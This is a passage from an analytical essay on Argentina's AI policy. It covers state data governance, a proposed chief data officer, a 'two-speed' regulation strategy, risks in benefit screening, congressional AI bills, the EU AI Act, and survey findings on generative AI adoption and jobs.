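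Unlike the bill's plan to repatriate people, this idea would let a professor in Toronto supervise an Argentine doctoral student or review a government contract without moving, and at little cost. But these emigrants have jobs elsewhere, so although they can advise an Argentine hospital, they are unlikely to be there when its system fails on a Sunday night. The network also cannot replace domestic training, because a region that trained fewer people would eventually have a smaller diaspora.

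### Paper files and 2,781 computer systems

The experts also need data to work on. Luvini and colleagues describe a data value chain with five steps: collection, storage, quality control and cleaning, processing, and "digital intelligence", the point at which somebody can use the results. The end of one chain can be the start of another. For instance, a hospital's cleaned records could train a diagnostic model, whose output would then enter new records. Errors are passed along the chain in the same way.

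In much of the Argentine state, data is not ready for training AI models. Some national and provincial agencies still manage their files on paper or keep critical data in spreadsheets. Paper files must be digitised before a model can be trained on them, and other offices may have no access to a spreadsheet on one official's computer. *Hacia un Estado Inteligente* (Luvini, Dias and colleagues, 2023), a Fundar paper on data governance, cites the national audit office's count of 2,781 different computer systems in the national public sector in 2019. Yankelevich is the last of the paper's five authors, three of whom also co-wrote the 2025 article.

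They illustrate the consequences with the emergency family income that the state paid during the pandemic. Planners expected it to reach about 4 million households. About 13.4 million people applied, and officials found that 8.9 million met the requirements, more than twice as many as planned. Better use of existing records might have narrowed the gap, although the pandemic also changed incomes faster than any register could track.

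State AI projects have suffered from the same disorder. According to the 2025 article, they were isolated, never grew beyond their first setting and cannot be repeated. Each new administration changes the structure of government and its goals, and part of the knowledge disappears. The article calls for one institution to keep the projects going and preserve what their staff have learned. However, it does not trace a single pilot from start to finish, so it is unclear how many ended because of politics and how many did not work.

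Later administrations kept at least one large system, GDE, which the government introduced in 2016 to handle the state's documents and files electronically. A 2018 decree obliges agencies to connect to Interoper.ar, a module for exchanging data between their systems, but they make little use of it. One likely reason is that an office can't process its files without GDE but can work without sharing data. This suggests that an AI tool would be more likely to survive an election if officials needed it for their daily work.

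### A national chief data officer

Argentina already has laws and decrees on data, but according to Luvini and colleagues (2023), agencies apply them unevenly and nobody is senior enough to make them comply. They interviewed specialists who had led state data projects and drew on discussions in a network of public-sector data workers. Their first recommendation is a national chief data officer, whose office would answer directly to the chief of cabinet and coordinate the whole administration.

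This officer would first assess how well each agency manages its data and catalogue who produces and uses each dataset. The next steps would be common rules and protocols for exchanging data, and a review of technical skills and computer security. Staff shortages are also part of the problem, because public bodies struggle to keep technical teams when private firms hire them away.

A comparison of three arrangements abroad found that formal design mattered less than political support. The United Kingdom and Spain have a central data chief, Brazil and the United States have councils of ministry representatives, and Australia and Thailand use separate agencies. British auditors found that the UK's structures failed because the rest of government did not back them, and Thailand later placed its agency directly under the prime minister. Brazil gave seats on its council to the tax authority and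 the social security institute, which held a lot of data but were reluctant to share it.

A post under the chief of cabinet would have the necessary power, but the next president could easily abolish it, and its proponents want a data policy that outlasts governments. The "sovereign AI" bill offers one way to combine power with continuity. Its AI agency would also sit under the chief of cabinet, but its directors would serve staggered six-year terms, and every national body would have to name its own data officer.

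Fundar has pursued the subject in other work. *Necesitamos un Estado Inteligente* (2023), a manifesto by the think tanks Fundar and CIPPEC that preceded the strategy paper, called for a state that knows, remembers and reasons with its data. Yankelevich contributed comments to *Usos inteligentes de datos en el Estado* (Ruiz Nicolini, Kunst and Dias, 2024) but did not co-write it.

Sharing data safely requires skilled staff as well as good rules. Fundar's *Not as Anonymous as You Think* (2021), whose summary names no author, describes a Harvard genome project that removed its volunteers' names and full addresses. Another Harvard laboratory still identified 43% of the people in a sample, using little more than their date of birth, postcode and gender together with outside sources such as electoral records. An Argentine ministry could make the same mistake by removing only names and addresses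 from medical records before giving them to a company that trains models. It would need someone on its staff who understood the risk and could prevent this.

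## Regulating AI while spreading its use

Luvini and colleagues think a ministry with clean records and a good data chief should start using AI before Congress has agreed on rules for it. They propose a two-speed ("bimodal") strategy, in which Argentina would continue its slow public debate on regulation, bias, access to data and privacy while the government took immediate steps to get firms and public bodies using AI.

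They argue that AI changes quickly and public debate is slow, so a country that waited for agreement before acting would fall behind. They want the first practical measures to start now, while people continue to debate the long-term vision. They also say that programmes must stay within what the public sector can carry out and pay for, which is sensible advice after the 2019 plan and CAMIA.

The argument works well for uses that are easy to stop. If an office summarises its own meeting notes with a language model and Congress later objects, the office can go back to writing them by hand. Other uses are harder to undo. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can still change a technology while it is new but cannot yet foresee its effects, and that by the time they know the effects, it has become hard to change. Early adoption would teach the Argentine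 state what needs regulating, but it would also give officials and suppliers a stake in whatever they had installed. A harmful AI system could survive changes of government, as the GDE document system did, because offices had come to depend on it.

### The state as a smart user

The state's main job in the fast half of the strategy is to be a "smart user" of AI. A smart user, whether a government, a firm or a citizen, understands what the tools can do, where they fail and how they affect decisions. For Luvini and colleagues, the state must also be able to choose and buy suitable tools, use them effectively and train staff. They hope such a state would improve its services and set an example for everyone else, but they stress that this is no substitute for getting companies to use AI in production.

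Government purchasing may matter most, because a large customer can set conditions without waiting for a law. Brazil's strategy calls for fairness, accountability and transparency in public tenders for algorithms, and Chile's makes ethical use part of public purchasing. Colombia proposes auditing the ethics of algorithms and publishing the results. An Argentine ministry could write similar terms into its next contract. The article describes these measures but does not recommend them for Argentina, although they would fit its strategy well.

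Argentina's national prosecutors' office, the Ministerio Público Fiscal, surveyed its employees on what they know about AI, how they use it and what they think of it, as part of its own AI programme. The survey also compared the tasks for which staff already use AI with those where they see the most potential. According to the office's report, *Informe encuesta IA MPF* (2026), training promotes professional use. The survey is a modest start, but a buyer should have this kind of information before signing a contract. The office is independent of the president, so it did not need a national strategy to run the survey.

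### Screening benefit claims

Luvini and colleagues do not test their strategy on a system that affects people's rights, such as one that screens benefit claims. During the pandemic, officials found 8.9 million applicants eligible for the emergency family income. If an AI system had screened the claims and wrongly rejected 2% of those eligible, about 178,000 people would have lost money they were owed. If they had all appealed, at half an hour per appeal, about 50 officials would have needed a year to review the cases, and families without income could not have waited that long.

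Something similar happened in the Netherlands, a richer and better organised state. From 2013 its tax authority used a model to pick out childcare benefit claims for extra checks, and the model gave higher risk scores to claimants without Dutch nationality. Over the years the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause, since officials also demanded full repayment for small mistakes. The country had data protection law throughout, so having rules on paper before adoption was not enough to prevent the harm.

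Argentina does have some rules. Its data protection law of 2000 bars judges and officials from basing a decision that assesses someone's conduct solely on an automated profile. This would give some protection to a claimant rejected by a computer. But the word "solely" weakens it, because an official who approves 300 of the computer's recommendations a day has technically made each decision.

A system like this needs some rules before it is adopted, but not a complete AI law. The agency could first run the model alongside its ordinary procedure, without letting it affect anyone, and compare the results for different groups. It could then require a named official to decide each refusal, give reasons and offer a quick appeal. It could also start with a safer task, such as searching the records for people who qualify but have not applied, because a mistaken invitation to apply does far less harm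 than a mistaken refusal.

Regulatory sandboxes are another way to connect the two speeds. In a sandbox, developers try out an AI system under supervision before selling it or using it on the general public, and the regulator learns from the trial. In their strategies, Chile planned to create sandboxes in certain areas by December 2025 and then consider others, while Brazil and Colombia proposed them only in general terms. Luvini and colleagues describe these plans but do not propose a sandbox for Argentina.

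They also don't say which uses should come first, which should wait for rules, who could stop a system that went wrong or who would compensate the people it harmed. They set no deadline for the slow debate. No Argentine government has finished an AI policy, so the debate could go on indefinitely while adoption continued, and the result would look much like the deregulation they criticise.

### Between Milei and Congress

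In principle, the two-speed strategy lies between the Milei government's refusal to regulate AI and the bills in Congress. Yet Perfil's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reported in June that the government was promoting a legal framework to attract AI investment. Such a framework would protect investors, which is different from protecting a person whose claim or job application a machine has rejected.

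Members of Congress introduced more than 25 bills on AI in 2024 alone, according to Luvini and colleagues. *Marcos regulatorios de la IA* (Guilera, Pomares and colleagues, 2025), which Luvini also co-wrote, analysed 43 that were under consideration. Many of the 2024 bills would regulate AI in general, while others deal with particular uses or would amend existing laws on personal data, intellectual property, consumer protection and crime. Congress passed none of them that year, and the five authors found no common approach.

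Two bills from 2023 show how far a draft can be from a workable law. Glasserman Apicella (2024), in *En Argentina ¿se busca regular la IA?*, reviewed nine bills for DataGénero, an organisation that studies data and gender. One, by Jimena Latorre and Facundo Manes of the centrist Radical party, would require every AI system to be registered at every stage of its life. The authorities would have to halt research, development or use that violated principles such as diversity, peace and justice, though developers could appeal. Glasserman Apicella supports the bill's spirit but finds it too brief, because it leaves the content of the regulation to the authority that would apply it. Registration would also be a heavy burden on small developers, since a student with a prototype would have to register it just as a bank would register its credit model.

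The other bill came from Victoria Morales Gorleri of PRO, Macri's centre-right party. It would create a supervisory authority, provide for the certification of AI systems, require risk assessments and give people a right to ask how an algorithm works. Glasserman Apicella welcomes these measures but objects that some of the wording is weak and that the bill does not settle who would sit on the authority. She thinks civil society must have seats. Support for regulation extends beyond the left, which makes the lack of agreement more striking.

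The two-speed strategy could help here if the fast half supplied evidence for the slow half. Legislators would learn more from the published results of ten public AI projects than from another general bill. The article doesn't make this link.

### Export markets and the European AI Act

In *Primera reunión informativa sobre proyectos de Inteligencia Artificial*, slides for a hearing with deputies on 6 August 2024, the computer scientist Fernando Schapachnik (2024) argued that without AI rules Argentina could lose the chance to export AI or host development centres and data centres. He said regulation and innovation are compatible, and pointed to the pharmaceutical industry as an example.

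He began with personal data. The European Union periodically reviews whether other countries protect it well enough for European data to flow there freely, and in January 2024 it confirmed that Argentina does. He then turned to the EU's AI Act, which sets standards for high-risk systems used in Europe wherever the supplier is based. He concluded that having no rules would isolate Argentina's innovators.

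The conclusion is more convincing than the argument for it. The AI Act's requirements apply to the product and its supplier, so an Argentine firm can comply even if Argentina has no rules of its own, as American firms do. Domestic rules could still make compliance cheaper by giving firms practice with similar requirements and encouraging local testing bodies, whose certificates Europe might accept under a future agreement. The point about data is stronger because Europe assesses the country's data law, and losing its approval would make business harder for every Argentine firm that handles European customers' records.

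El Cronista's *Por qué la falta de regulaciones en Argentina puede bloquear el acceso* went further, suggesting that the lack of rules could keep Argentina out of the trade agreement between the EU and Mercosur, the South American bloc. The two sides signed it in January 2026, when Argentina still had no general AI law.

Luvini and colleagues say almost nothing about the AI Act beyond its threshold for training computation, which they wrongly give as 10^24 operations. The correct figure is 10^25. They argue that the threshold is less arbitrary than it looks because certain abilities emerge in models at about that size. This is doubtful, because the paper they cite, by Wei and colleagues (2022), found that different abilities appeared at very different amounts of computation. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a lower figure, 10^23, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

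The guidelines' rule on modified models matters more to Argentina. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on the duties of a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so most Argentine firms that adapt models would not have those duties. They could still have others, depending on what their product does. For example, the Act treats systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, however small the model, while a limit based on computation would not cover them.

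The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases until December 2027. Even after passing the law, the EU has struggled to keep to its own timetable, which supports the authors' point about pace.

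### Who already uses AI

Argentines have begun using AI without waiting for regulation or for efforts to spread its use. Yankelevich and 12 co-authors surveyed 1,589 adults online in August and September 2025 for *Encuesta Nacional sobre Adopción de IA en Argentina* (Avenburg, Bendersky and colleagues, 2025). The survey, by Fundar and CEPE, a policy centre at Torcuato Di Tella University, covered only generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images or code.

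In its summary of Yankelevich's interview, Canal-AR names a different partner, the small-business research group Observatorio PyME. It may be referring to a separate survey, since Avenburg and colleagues mention a pilot study of companies. But the findings it describes closely match those of the published survey of individuals, with high adoption, "gigantic" gaps by age and socioeconomic level, and no gender gap.

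| Group | Use generative AI for personal purposes |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 45.5% |
| Adults born from 1997 | 63.9% |
| Born 1946 to 1964 | 29.0% |
| High income | 58.9% |
| Low income | 29.7% |
| Women | 48.2% |
| Men | 43.1% |

Women were slightly ahead, but with roughly 800 people of each gender, a five-point difference is about what chance alone could produce even in a random sample. This sample was not random, because the respondents came from an existing panel of internet users. The researchers set quotas for gender, age, education, income level and region, and gave extra weight to underrepresented groups, but they could not include people who are offline. The true gaps by age and income are probably wider, because older and poorer people are more likely to lack internet access.

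The figures are also going out of date quickly. Weekly use of AI tools in Argentina rose from 21% to 68% in two years, according to research from Oxford's Reuters Institute reported in *Según Oxford, la Argentina lidera el boom del uso de la inteligencia* (Costa, 2026). The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the method may explain part of the difference.

In 2025, 27.5% of employed respondents were using or exploring generative AI at work. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an economist and co-author of the survey, called the gap between talk and reality "enormous" in El Cronista's *Del piloto a la escala*. Most of these workers had started on their own. Only 16% said their organisation had an official AI strategy and only 13.7% had received training from their organisation, while 82.2% used free versions. Yankelevich calls it Shadow AI when employees use AI tools on their own initiative,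 outside their employer's plans or control.

The survey gives good evidence that workers started using AI before their employers adopted it, but weaker evidence that they did so without their employers' knowledge. A small firm with no official strategy may still know that its accountant uses ChatGPT. The published results do not show how many employers knew, or how many workers pasted in customers' details. The percentages also come from at most about 440 people.

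Shadow AI complicates the two-speed strategy. It supports the claim that people will adopt AI without waiting for Congress, but it also suggests that the state has less need to speed adoption up. Avenburg and colleagues conclude that the policy challenge is to make use thoughtful, ethical and productive rather than faster. Four of them, including Yankelevich, had co-written the article that called for immediate steps to spread AI. The two positions are compatible if "adoption" means organised use by firms and ministries, with training and some control over data. In that case, a ministry's first step might be to find out which chatbots its staff already use.

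The public also favoured regulating AI, by 61% to 18.7% in the survey, and support was highest among the oldest respondents. Asked what role the state should take, 45.6% chose regulating AI to protect rights. Only 15.1% chose promoting AI in the public sector, the least popular of the five answers, so a government that wanted to lead by example would have to persuade people first.

### What the survey can and cannot say about jobs

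Avenburg and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that AI complements workers rather than replacing them. Of those who used it at work, 62.2% said they did the same tasks in less time and 26.9% said they did more tasks. Both figures reflect workers' own impressions. People who found the tools useless had probably stopped using them, and the researchers did not ask people who had lost a job to AI about it as a separate group.

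Workers who save time with AI may still lose their jobs. If ten clerks each finish their usual work in 20% less time, their employer can process more files with all ten or the same number with eight. To learn which happens, researchers would have to compare hiring, dismissals and pay over time in firms that adopt AI and similar firms that do not. The survey did not do this, so its results cover use and opinions but not employment.

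Even the opinions depend heavily on the question, since someone can expect jobs to disappear and still worry more about privacy. In the survey, 20.6% named job loss among their greatest concerns about AI, far fewer than named ethics, privacy and security. But Perfil reported that 54% thought AI could replace human jobs. According to Primera Fuente's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), 47% of Argentines in a Pew Research Center survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

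Schapachnik quoted a more alarming figure to Congress. *Impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial generativa en el empleo asalariado registrado*, a 2023 study attributed to the Labour Ministry, estimated that 54% of formal private-sector jobs, about 3 million, were in occupations where generative AI could do at least half the tasks. The estimate measures exposure and assumes that everyone adopts the technology fully. According to the study, the real effect will be gradual and will depend on investment, how firms reorganise work and public policy. The estimate also leaves out informal workers, who make up a large part of the Argentine labour force.

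In Canal-AR's summary, Yankelevich discusses who uses AI but doesn't forecast its effect on jobs. The joint survey recommends training, which seems right whether AI mostly changes jobs or removes them. But people who lose their jobs would also need an income while they retrain.

### Risks beyond bias and privacy

Luvini and colleagues worry mainly about bias, privacy and improper use. They do not discuss catastrophic risks or the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI systems, and they mention artificial general intelligence only as something great powers are competing to achieve. Schapachnik told deputies about cases such as Amazon's recruitment system, which discriminated by gender, and set aside what he called the "Terminator" scenario.

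This emphasis is understandable for a country that trains no frontier models, since Argentine law could do little about how an American or Chinese laboratory trains its models. But a smart user also has to decide how much freedom to give the systems it buys. A ministry that lets an AI agent change records or send payments needs to limit what the agent can do without approval and make sure that staff can shut it down. Those safeguards belong in the fast half of the strategy because the ministry would need them as soon as it switched the agent on.
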